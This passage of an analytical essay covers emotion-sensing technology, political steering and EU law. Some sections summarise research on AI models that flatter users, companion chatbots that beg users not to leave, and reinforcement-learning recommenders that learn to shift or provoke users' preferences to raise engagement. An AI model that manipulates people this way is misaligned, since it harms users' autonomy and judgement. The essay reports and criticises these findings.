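Prégent's ideal software would detect faked emotion, but less capable software may reward it. The law professor Frank Pasquale argues in Real Life's *More Than a Feeling* that affective computing is "just as much an engine as a camera", because people adjust what they display to get the result they want. They do this with each other too, but he thinks software is easier to fool because it has less information. Its judgements can also matter more, because one system may score a great many people. Even a wrong label such as "angry" can influence decisions once it is in a database.

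Pasquale gives the example of a "spiral of servility". After widely publicised police killings, most people might approach officers with extreme deference. Software trained on their behaviour would treat that deference as normal and give suspects "obedience scores". Anyone who behaved less submissively would then look suspicious and could be in more danger, which would give everyone a reason to be more submissive.

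The spiral continues because the cut-off rises with the average. Suppose the software rates deference from 0 to 10 and flags anyone more than two points below the average, which is 5. People learn to avoid scoring below 3, and many score well above it to be safe, so the average rises to 6. After the developers update the software, it flags anyone who scores below 4, and someone whose score was acceptable last year has to defer more. If the cut-off stayed at 3, people would adjust once and the spiral would stop.

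Pasquale offers this as a warning and doesn't claim that any police force uses such a score. But some real systems do encourage a particular display. Uguz notes that emotion monitoring can push students to be attentive or at least to "pretend" to be. Some call-centre software is designed to change how agents sound by prompting them to show more sympathy. A caller who hears a sympathetic voice can't tell whether the agent noticed their distress or was prompted by the software.

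Workers also perform emotions when no software is monitoring them, such as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this "emotional labour" in 1983. Because workers already do this, Pasquale's claim is difficult to test at work. Interviews can reveal that monitored workers hide their feelings, and why, but showing that monitoring makes them do so more would require comparing them with unmonitored people in the same job.

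Hochschild also distinguished between surface acting, which changes the outward display, and deep acting, which tries to change the feeling itself. Surface acting can improve the scores given by software that reads only faces, so a manager might think morale had improved when employees had merely learned to smile at the camera. Software that worked as well as Prégent imagines would detect the faked smiles, leaving employees under pressure to change what they felt.

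### Who has the last word on an emotion

Some writers accept that software will estimate emotions and ask who should decide what the estimates mean. Ryan Kim proposes "affective sovereignty", which the preprint *Implementing Affective Sovereignty* defines as people's right to remain the "ultimate interpreters of their own emotions". Writing on Substack as profryankim, Kim asks who has the authority "to make the inference decisive" and suggests override, abstention, consent, scoping and audit as safeguards.

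In Maria's case, override would let her replace "anxious" with "in a hurry", and abstention would make the software withhold a label when its confidence was too low. The system would need her consent, and scoping would limit where it could use the result. An audit would let someone check whether it had followed these rules. Inoshita describes the design as also including a penalty for contradicting a person's own account, which the software must weigh before doing so. Kim tested the mechanism in simulations, which can show that the design is workable but not how people would use it.

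Kim defends the right on ethical grounds and holds that it applies even when the software predicts well. Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement. If software cannot recover the full meaning of an ambiguous expression, as Inoshita argues, its label shouldn't be final. The person concerned should have the final say, because they know most about the context and could be harmed by a false label that changed how they saw themselves.

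Inoshita concedes that software may have limited authority when an expression is hardly ambiguous. Inoshita's argument therefore protects Maria least when almost everyone would agree that she sounds frightened, which is also when a campaign would be most confident about exploiting her fear. Kim's ethical argument and Prégent's argument from the purpose of expressions don't have this weakness, since neither depends on the expression being ambiguous.

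People can also be wrong about their own emotions. Maria might insist that she isn't angry while slamming the cupboard doors, and her brother might be right to disagree. Inoshita replies that she can have final authority without being infallible, because that authority rests on her responsibility for making sense of her own situation. This is a sensible rule for what a company records or acts on, but it would be a poor one for conversation if it stopped her brother from telling her she seemed angry.

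Even a perfect right to correct emotion labels would not help Maria if a system learned directly from her clicks and never labelled her emotion. To control how it influenced her, she would need some say over which messages it chose and how it measured success.

### Companions that never argue

Some people now discuss their feelings with companion chatbots. De Alencar (2025), in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, argues that this could make people less able to live with disagreement. A companion offers instant empathy and never contradicts the user, so people may spend less time with others, who are more demanding, and lose practice at listening and negotiating. De Alencar draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's view that modern societies increasingly avoid whatever is strange or challenging, but presents no data on companion users.

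Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, those who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the model again. This is consistent with Shin and colleagues' finding that most models encouraged risky plans more when users sounded distressed, although the users in that study were simulated.

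These experiments concern personal conflicts and plans, and they don't show that people become less tolerant of political opponents. They also don't follow people for months, which is how long a habit might take to weaken. A survey that found less tolerance among companion users would not show that companions reduce tolerance, because people who dislike disagreement may be more likely to choose a companion.

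The claim that companions never cause friction is also too strong, because several of those tested by De Freitas and colleagues complained or begged when users tried to leave. Other chatbots readily contradict people, as the models did in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. Constant agreement is therefore a company's design choice, though Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that users may reward companies for it.

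### Sensing as an aid to understanding

Software could make conversation more equal for people who find expressions hard to read or cannot see them. In a 2019 trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, Catalin Voss and colleagues gave some of the children smart glasses that identified the expressions of people in front of them and gave the wearer a cue. Families used the glasses at home for six weeks alongside the children's usual treatment, while a comparison group received only the usual treatment.

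Children with the glasses improved by 4.6 points more than children without them on a standard measure of social skills, on which the typical spread between children is 15 points. The other three main measures showed no clear benefit. Parents supplied the ratings and knew whether their child had used the glasses, so their hopes may have influenced their answers. Such a device could also teach a child that anger means a scowl. Barrett and colleagues found that angry people usually don't scowl, so that child would miss most cases of anger.

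The glasses still differ greatly from the campaign's use of Maria's voice. The child's relatives knew that the software was reading them, and they could say when it was wrong. The result went to someone in the conversation, who used it to understand the others better. Microsoft made a similar distinction in 2022, when it withdrew emotion detection from its general face-analysis service but kept it for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

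Such aids can still expose people. Prégent imagines a man called Alfred who wears sensing glasses and a watch to manage his stress. At dinner, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two other guests see it. Alfred chose the device himself, but it revealed something he would never have said. A private display would have prevented this, but it would not protect the other guests if the glasses were also reading their faces.

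Software can also help people understand each other without estimating anyone's emotions. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,574 Americans with opposing views on gun control talked in pairs online. In some conversations, an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase a message before sending it. That person could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. The partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation as better and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but their opinions on gun control did not change.

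## How steering could affect the formation of political values and participation

Suppose Maria votes against a clinic tax. Officials count her vote the same way whether she studied the budget, lost an argument with her brother or watched a campaign's warning every night for a month. Philosophers disagree about whether the way she reached her decision should matter to a democracy.

### Does it matter how people reach their views?

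In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey agreed with critics that majority rule would be foolish if it meant only counting heads. He thought a majority gets its authority from what happens before the vote, when people argue, hear minority opinions and adjust their own. He concluded that democracies most needed to improve "the methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion". Dewey also believed that people discover what they need partly by talking about shared problems. If so, a town voting on a tax has no fixed opinion before it discusses the tax, and anyone who distorts the discussion changes the opinion it forms.

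Deliberative democrats made this idea into a test of legitimacy. In 1989, the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that a decision is legitimate if it could come from free and reasoned agreement among equals. Habermas, who belongs to the same tradition, distinguished talk aimed at agreement from talk aimed at a result. By Cohen's standard, if the campaign won Maria's vote by frightening her at midnight, that vote is poor evidence of what she would accept after hearing both sides.

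Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher, raised a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to a fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People may likewise stop wanting what they cannot have. A town that has gone without a clinic for twenty years, for example, may no longer ask for one. A government that satisfies people's remaining wants has therefore not necessarily treated them well.

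Software that filters information could weaken political discussion. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) argues that people reason better when others criticise their arguments, but that they need some shared facts to do this. Personalised feeds may give neighbours different facts. Riva's argument is conceptual, and the paper presents no data to test it.

The rival view is that votes count whatever their causes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy in 1942 as a method by which leaders compete for votes. He thought that politicians largely manufacture the popular will, much as advertisers manufacture tastes, but that voters could still throw out a government. The political scientist Adam Przeworski later defended a similarly minimal view, arguing that elections let rivals settle who governs without bloodshed. Another argument for the view is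 egalitarian. Everyone gets opinions from parents, friends and newspapers, and an official with the power to separate genuine from manufactured opinions could use it to discount opponents' votes.

A democracy can count every vote equally and still limit what campaigns may do to win votes, as it does by banning bribery. Even Schumpeter's followers have reason to worry if only the governing party can steer people effectively, since voters might then struggle to remove it. Both sides therefore need to know what steering could do in practice. Steering might change what people want, prompt some groups to act more than others, or make people withdraw from politics.

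### Making people easier to please

A contextual bandit chooses each message for its immediate result. Some recommender systems instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximize its total reward over a series of choices. Such a program can favour a choice that brings less reward now if it changes the person in a way that brings more reward later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small example. A system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns the system −100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. After n conspiracy theories, the total is:

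−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and 100 after three. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, a system that plans one step ahead will leave him alone, while one that plans three or more will convert him. The designers only asked the system to satisfy Bob at each moment, by whatever standards he had then.

A better rule is hard to write. If the designers judge the system by Bob's original preferences, he is safe in this example. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when they measured his preferences, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because the system then faces no penalty for converting him. A very cautious rule would allow the system to influence Bob only if every version of him would be at least as satisfied as if the system had left him alone. In this example,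 the system would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and concluded that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too restrictive to be useful.

They also point out that the same numbers could describe a change that seems good, as when Bob is a student who hates poetry at first and comes to love it. Because the numbers can be the same for education and manipulation, the designers would have to look at how the change came about, which was Dewey's concern.

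An earlier simulation, reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a program would find such a strategy by itself. Its artificial users gradually adopted whatever preferences the recommender made convenient, and users with certain preferences were easier to please because they chose more predictably. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed users towards one of these preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one trained only on the next click. But when judged by the preferences users started with, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the recommender trained on the next click.

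Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-run recommender for moving users away from their original preferences, or from those they would have developed if shown items at random. Its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might well refuse to accept it.

The political version of this problem is called "user tampering". Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a program to recommend articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources to five simulated users, with 30 recommendations for each. Some research on social media suggests that seeing a lot of opposing content can harden people's views, so the researchers built this effect into the simulated users. For every user except the centrist, the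 program learned to find out which side the user favoured, show mostly articles from the other side, and then return to the favoured side to collect the extra clicks.

An invented example shows how annoying a reader can increase clicks. Suppose Maria's brother clicks on 30% of articles from his own side and 10% from the other, but seeing ten opposing articles would annoy him enough to raise his click rate for his own side to 60%. Showing him thirty articles from his own side would get 9 clicks. Showing him ten opposing articles first would get 1 click, and the next twenty, from his own side, would get 12, for a total of 13. With only fifteen articles to show, starting with ten opposing ones would get 4 clicks, compared with 4.5 if all fifteen came from his own side.

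Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a useful test for tampering, which is to check whether the program would have learned to make different recommendations if its recommendations could not change the user. A platform could run this comparison in a simulation, but outsiders would find that very difficult.

Nobody seems to have shown that a deployed system learned to change its users' political values because doing so increased engagement. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences could change, and say that they chose conditions in which the recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. Experiments with real people provide evidence for some of the steps in this process. In experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), people's ratings of a television programme moved towards a made-up rating they had seen beforehand. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to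 leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and those who left became less polarised on political issues but knew less about the news. In another experiment, reordering people's feeds for ten days changed how warmly they felt towards the other party. Researchers chose what to change in all these experiments, so none of them tested whether a program would discover such changes itself.

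Planning further ahead is sometimes better for users. A system that plans only for the short term may favour clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people distrust the site. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

Neither simulation included emotion sensing, though a reading of the brother's anger might tell a system sooner whether the opposing articles were working.

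### Anger, fear and who turns out

Steering can also affect an election without changing anyone's values. In 2000, the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out affective intelligence theory, an influential account of how emotions affect voters. They argued that people usually rely on political habits, such as loyalty to a party, and that enthusiasm reinforces these habits. When something seems unfamiliar or threatening, people feel anxious, which interrupts the habit and makes them look for information. Later versions of the theory treat anger separately, as a response to familiar opponents, and hold that it strengthens existing loyalties.

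If this is right, making Maria anxious could turn her into a more careful voter. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found some support for this in 2008. Anxious participants in their experiments sought more political information and learned more from it, while angry participants did not. But Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian, in *Anxious Politics* (2015), found that anxious people pay particular attention to threatening news and are more likely to trust leaders who promise protection. Maria might search for the clinic's accounts and find only more of the campaign's warnings.

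Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz questioned the theory in 2008, arguing that much of the survey evidence could reflect reverse causation, since people who already dislike a candidate will say that the candidate makes them anxious. Experiments that assign people to feel an emotion avoid this problem, although the emotion is usually milder than real political fear.

The evidence on participation is clearer for anger than for fear. Valentino and colleagues reported in 2011 that anger mobilised Americans more than anxiety or enthusiasm did, based on an experiment, a survey of the 2008 electorate and national election surveys from 1980 to 2004. Angry people tend to think that someone is to blame and that they can do something about it. Frightened people are less certain and may either act or avoid the subject.

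Turnout can therefore rise while deliberation gets worse. If an angry campaign persuades 500 more of the town's 10,000 voters to take part, but they become less willing to listen to the other side, Dewey might see a decline even though turnout has improved by five percentage points. Anger can also improve a debate, however. If the town has ignored patients' complaints about the clinic for years, the patients' anger may finally get those complaints discussed.

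A campaign that could estimate emotions might try to anger only its own supporters. It could also try to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting, because 100 of them staying at home changes the margin as much as 100 new votes for the campaign. In 2020 Channel 4 News, a British television programme, reported that a database from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". The campaign's digital director had earlier said he was almost sure that it had not targeted Black voters. An algorithm assigned people to the categories using personal data, not emotion readings, and the label doesn't show that anyone stayed at home as a result.

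Messages that discourage voting have small measured effects. The 2020 advertising campaign against Trump, for example, barely reduced turnout among people likely to favour him. But the public would struggle to detect such discouragement, because only the recipients would see the messages and many people abstain for other reasons.

### Holding back under surveillance

Maria might also respond by saying less. Researchers call this a chilling effect or self-censorship. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of the consequences. The paper studied Twitter posts after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. Users in Hong Kong were more than twice as likely as a comparison group to delete old posts, and they posted less about politically sensitive subjects. Because the law threatened people with prison, the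 study can't separate the law's effect from that of surveillance. The paper notes that there is very little large-scale research of this kind.

Evidence from democracies often concerns Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 about American internet surveillance. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about 20% afterwards. The Intercept (2016) quoted Penney calling this kind of deterrence "a real threat to proper democratic debate". The same article describes a study that found a similar decline in Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble. Both declines were in reading or searching, which suggests that surveillance can affect how people form opinions as well as whether they express them.

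Elizabeth Stoycheff tested how government monitoring affects speech by reminding some American participants of it, then asking the whole group whether they would respond to a Facebook post about air strikes. Among participants who thought they were in the minority, those who had been reminded were less willing to speak up, including some who considered the surveillance justified. She concluded that such programmes "may threaten the disclosure of minority views" (quoted in Social Science Space, 2016). Participants only stated what they would do, which may differ from what they do when nobody has just mentioned surveillance.

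Researchers in Switzerland have since followed a representative sample of internet users for six weeks. They sent each person 19 prompts on sensitive subjects such as politics, religion and health, some of which, chosen at random, drew attention to data collection. They concluded that these reminders caused subtle self-censorship, and found no evidence that the effect was stronger among women, older people or the less educated.

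The best evidence on protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition, covering 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 (MIT News, *How AI-tocracy emerges*). Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To test whether the purchases caused the drop, the study used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

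This is strong evidence that the purchases suppressed protest, but it doesn't show exactly how. People may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to identify them, or the police may have used the cameras to find organisers and stop protests early. Only the first is a chilling effect. The result also can't simply be applied to emotion sensing, because facial recognition identifies people without estimating how they feel, and being identified is the greater threat to an angry protester.

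ARTICLE 19's *Emotion recognition technology report* argues that emotion recognition would chill expression because people would conform to "good" expressions to avoid labels such as "suspicious" or "inattentive". This fits Penney's theory, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2021), that uncertain people mostly follow the social norm instead of falling silent. If so, counting attendance at a public meeting could miss the effect of emotion-sensing cameras, because people might still come but keep their faces calm and their objections mild.

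The closest test with emotion software is a small study of online comments, *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025). Participants who received feedback about the emotions in their own comments reported feeling censored, while another group without this feature did not. They felt this way even though the software was meant to help them and nobody was threatening punishment. But feeling censored is different from withholding an opinion, and the study was not specifically about politics.

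A chilling effect also requires people to know or suspect that someone is watching. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka argue that authoritarian governments largely hide their digital control from the public and use propaganda to make it seem normal. Steering and chilling therefore tend to occur under different conditions. Voice analysis that Maria has never heard of can't make her hold back, but she is also in no position to resist the messages it helps select.

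### Governments and campaigns that read the public mood

In 2022 the media researchers Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay set out three scenarios for the "civic body", their term for citizens taken together. In the first, a government continuously tracks how the population feels through social media and sensors in transport, workplaces and wearables, and adjusts its policies and messages accordingly. They point to Dubai, where since 2016 the authorities have collected data on how residents and visitors feel about city services. Ministers could use such a system to learn that a new bus timetable is making people miserable, but also to learn how much hardship people will put up with.

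In the second scenario, campaigns use bodily signals to find the messages that move each group of voters. Bakir and McStay add that if fake videos become common, politicians may have to wear lie detectors or similar devices to prove that they mean what they say. In the third scenario, publishers make money from news that software writes to provoke particular groups. The publishers measure the response to each story and use it to improve the next.

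These scenarios are possible futures, not predictions, and they depend on different assumptions. The government in the first needs to track only average feelings, which emotion software can do more reliably than it can track an individual's, if conditions stay the same. The second depends on much better readings of individuals, or at least on finding messages that work differently on people in different moods. The third is the most plausible in the short term because it needs no sensors, since clicks and angry reactions already provide the feedback.

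In January 2020, Bakir and McStay asked more than 2,000 British adults about five uses of emotion profiling. Respondents disliked the political use most; 66% were not comfortable with campaigns profiling people on social media to choose political advertisements, while 58% objected to employers tracking workers' emotions with bodily data. Bakir and McStay propose that societies protect the "mental integrity" of individuals and of the public as a whole.

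Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, warned that a government might begin by using digital devices to nudge its citizens towards healthier or greener behaviour, but could use the same methods to obtain "certain election results". Helbing compared people influenced this way to people acting under hypnosis, and described a choice between a society run from the top and one in which people make decisions together.

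A governing party that controlled such a system could use public money and public data to stay in power, even if the system could not hypnotise voters. This should worry even those who think that votes count whatever their causes. But Helbing is too confident about how well the methods work, writing that predictions of individual behaviour seem to be right more than 90% of the time and then warning that conclusions from large datasets are often wrong. Government nudges in the United States have typically changed behaviour by a percentage point or two. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but it is far from control over a population.

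### When targeting might be legitimate

Governments also have good reasons to reach some people and not others. *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy* (Andrić and Kasirzadeh, 2023) examines British public campaigns that used personal data. In one, the Home Office sent fire safety messages through smart speakers to people who had recently bought candles on Amazon. In another, the National Crime Agency showed warnings to teenagers who searched for cybercrime services, and officers visited some young people at home. There is evidence that the second campaign reduced cybercrime.

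Andrić and Kasirzadeh identify three problems with such campaigns. The government has not published a full list of them, so voters can't hold it to account. People who gave their data for another purpose did not agree to its use in these campaigns, and may censor themselves if they think a search could lead to a visit from an officer. Targeting can also reinforce discrimination, as when a campaign against knife crime put messages on fried-chicken boxes and aimed online advertisements at young Black men in poor parts of London.

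They still think targeting can be legitimate if it meets five conditions, which they take from work by Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari. The government must justify the campaign publicly, make sure it serves equality, and involve the people affected in its design. It must also protect their data, including by getting informed consent, and let others check how the system works. An independent body would enforce these conditions. The third condition goes back to Dewey's idea that a public can find out what is in its interest only by discussing it.

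A Scottish campaign against violence involved people in its design. Police Scotland interviewed people who had escaped violence in poor areas of Glasgow and Dundee, used their stories to make a short film, and asked them whether it was realistic. Within three months, almost 500 people in the target group contacted the Scottish Violence Reduction Unit for help. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have asked for help anyway.

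Andrić and Kasirzadeh don't discuss emotion sensing specifically, but their conditions would rule out much of what the campaign does to Maria. A health department could ask residents whether they were worried about the clinic and send accurate information to those who said yes. It would struggle to publicly justify analysing their voices and contacting them when they were most frightened. Equality would also be a problem, because emotion software wrongly detects anger more often in some dialects than in others. But the conditions apply to governments, and political campaigns have the most reason to frighten Maria.

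Information about emotions can also help people resist manipulation. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, tested prompts that appear when someone is about to share a false post designed to cause anger. Two new prompts included a pie chart of earlier readers' emotions, such as 39% anger and 24% disgust. One also included a request to imagine followers who always smile at the user's posts, which the researchers called distraction. The other included a note that the post might be intended to provoke an emotional response. For comparison, the researchers tested a copy of a 2020 Twitter prompt that only invited people to add a comment.

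The main trial involved 400 people in Japan. Among those who had said they would share a false post, 66.3% still would after the distraction prompt, 69.8% after the prompt about the post's intention, and 77.9% after the copy of Twitter's prompt. Only the distraction prompt did significantly better than Twitter's. Participants had chosen to share false posts only about 100 times in total, so the gap between those two prompts amounts to about ten decisions. The trial also measured only what people said they would share, not actual sharing.

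Most of the benefit in the main trial may have come from the request to think about followers, not from the emotion chart. In a pilot study, 47 people imagined how an angry user would respond to nine prompts. When the prompt was the chart alone, 62% said the user would still repost, more than for any other prompt. Testing the request without the chart would have shown whether the chart added anything.

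These prompts differ from the midnight warning because the user can see them, knows why they have appeared and can ignore them. They also don't estimate the user's own emotions. But they steer people away from anger, and anger is sometimes justified. Suzuki and Inaba didn't test them on true posts, so nobody knows whether they would also discourage Maria's neighbours from sharing accurate news that the clinic is about to close.

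## What the law restricts at each stage

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on emotion sensing, set out in three main laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The third law regulates political advertising. Elsewhere, courts and legislators have mostly dealt with one stage at a time.

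The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as emotion recognition by 16 months. The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Limits on targeting political advertisements | 10 October 2025 |
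| Duty to tell people about chatbots and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk emotion recognition and election software | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Software on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless it is for public authorities or its design later changes significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before then.

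### Collecting the signals

The GDPR applies only if someone can identify the person concerned. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of an advertising screen at Piccadilly Circus in London that used cameras to choose ads by the age, gender and mood of passers-by. If nobody could identify those people, the GDPR did not apply, and some data protection authorities seem to accept this reasoning. Valcke, Clifford and Dessers, in *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era*, think such cameras raise serious ethical questions even if they are lawful.

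A mood label stored with Maria's name or phone number is personal data. Whoever holds it needs a legal ground for using it, such as her consent, and must tell her what it is for. The GDPR gives stronger protection to a fixed list of "special categories", including health data, data revealing political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may use these only under an exception, such as explicit consent.

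Emotion is not on the list of specially protected data, so Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga explain that protection depends on the signal used to detect it. Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity count as health data and are protected. A face or voice analysed only for emotion does not qualify, because the software isn't using it to identify anyone. The sentiment of a text does not qualify either. A watch's crude stress reading therefore gets more protection than a recording of a frightened voice, which they call "a significant gap in legal protection".

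The gap is narrower when people express themselves in words. If Maria writes that she fears losing her treatment and opposes the tax, her message reveals information about her health and politics, regardless of how software classifies her mood. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stronger protection also covers data that reveal such information indirectly.

The AI Act bans one method of collection: indiscriminately gathering faces from the internet or CCTV to build a facial recognition database. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the ban does not cover voice samples, or faces used to train a model without identifying anyone. A company collecting photographs to train emotion software would still have to comply with the GDPR.

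The São Paulo court took a stricter view of anonymous cameras than some European authorities. ViaQuatro argued that its metro doors detected faces without recognising anyone, but the judge treated the data as biometric, and therefore sensitive under Brazil's data protection law, and found that the company needed passengers' consent. She also relied on consumer law, because ViaQuatro had not properly informed its customers. The 2023 appeal decision left that reasoning unchanged.

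China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and only with clear signs. Using the images for anything else requires each person's separate consent. As written, the law seriously restricts a shop that wants to read customers' moods, but it restricts the police much less.

American rules vary by state. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 depending on how culpable the company was. But the law was written with identification in mind, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover face measurements that could not identify anyone. The law therefore probably does not cover some emotion software.

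Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from other information. It would cover a headband's reading of someone's brain activity, but not a guess about their state of mind based on their typing.

### Inferring the emotion

The EU's clearest ban on inferring emotions protects workers, job applicants, pupils and students. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice software to track its agents' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking callers' anger. A university may use eye-tracking to catch cheating in an online exam, but not to detect anxiety. The headbands that Chinese schoolchildren wore would almost certainly break the rule in a European school, because the guidelines count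 brain signals as biometric data and ban schools from inferring pupils' attention.

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic worker understand colleagues' expressions. It may also measure stress in someone handling dangerous chemicals, if it has no less intrusive way to keep them safe and does not use the readings to judge their performance. It is not allowed to monitor stress across an office or look for signs of burnout. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. Fatigue and pain are physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover drowsiness warnings in cars.

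Text sentiment analysis probably falls outside the ban too, although the ban refers simply to AI systems that infer emotions. Elsewhere, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, which is data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The Commission applies that definition to the ban for consistency. On this reading, the ban covers software that analyses the rhythm of an employee's typing but not software that analyses the words of their emails. However, the Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, so a court could decide that the ban's broader wording also protects workers from text analysis.

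The GDPR also defines "biometric" data more narrowly than the AI Act, requiring that the data can identify someone. When software analyses a recording of Maria's voice for fear, the recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act without being special-category data under the GDPR.

The EU generally allows emotion recognition from biometric data outside work and education, subject to conditions. Organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it no later than when they first encounter it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *EU AI Act update*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that giving notice does not by itself make the use lawful. From December 2027, duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and checks on training data, will also apply. The workplace ban would not cover a crowd monitor that measures only the general mood of a station,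 because it does not infer any particular person's emotions.

The Act bans software that uses biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion. A campaign would probably be breaking the law if it classified voters with software like McDuff and Picard's, which predicted viewers' preferred candidate from their faces. A campaign that used the same cameras to classify voters as "happy" or "angry" might not be.

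### Choosing whom to target

The EU's political advertising regulation limits how a campaign can use an emotion estimate. According to the European Commission's summary of the main rules for online advertisements, a campaign may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data from them and has their explicit consent. It may not profile people using special-category data or target anyone who is at least a year below voting age. It must also disclose that it is targeting people and explain the main criteria, including any use of AI.

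A campaign therefore could not use stress readings from Maria's watch to target an advertisement at her, because those readings are health data. It could perhaps use her anxious tone of voice with her explicit consent, but few people seem likely to agree to an honestly worded request. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect, citing legal uncertainty.

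Commercial advertisers have more freedom, because the workplace ban does not apply to billboards or voice assistants that detect customers' emotions to choose an advertisement. But the Commission regards some commercial targeting as manipulation. In its example, a company secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

Software meant to influence voters is in a separate high-risk category. This category covers systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election, a referendum or how people vote, as quoted in European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026). It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. European Partnership for Democracy argues that very few systems will qualify in practice. One difficulty is the word "intended",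 since a company can describe a persuasive chatbot as a tool for answering questions.

### Changing what people do

The AI Act bans some manipulation wherever it happens, whether or not software has sensed anyone's emotions. Four conditions must all hold, as the European Commission sets out:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
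3. These substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation does not require intent. The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training, which could cover a bandit algorithm that learns by trial and error to frighten people at midnight. But a supplier whose system manipulates people only incidentally does not breach the ban if it has taken suitable precautions.

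The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in politics. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Broader harm to society can add to these, but the guidelines say that individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". If a campaign used manipulative messages to change 1,000 votes out of 100,000, it could decide a close referendum, yet each of those voters might be as healthy and well off as before.

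A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if the vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the harm is significant. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and temporary unemployment can too, but loneliness does not because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning would exclude an ordinary bout of anxiety. The campaign could therefore exploit Maria's fear without breaching this ban, unless her anxiety amounted to a disability.

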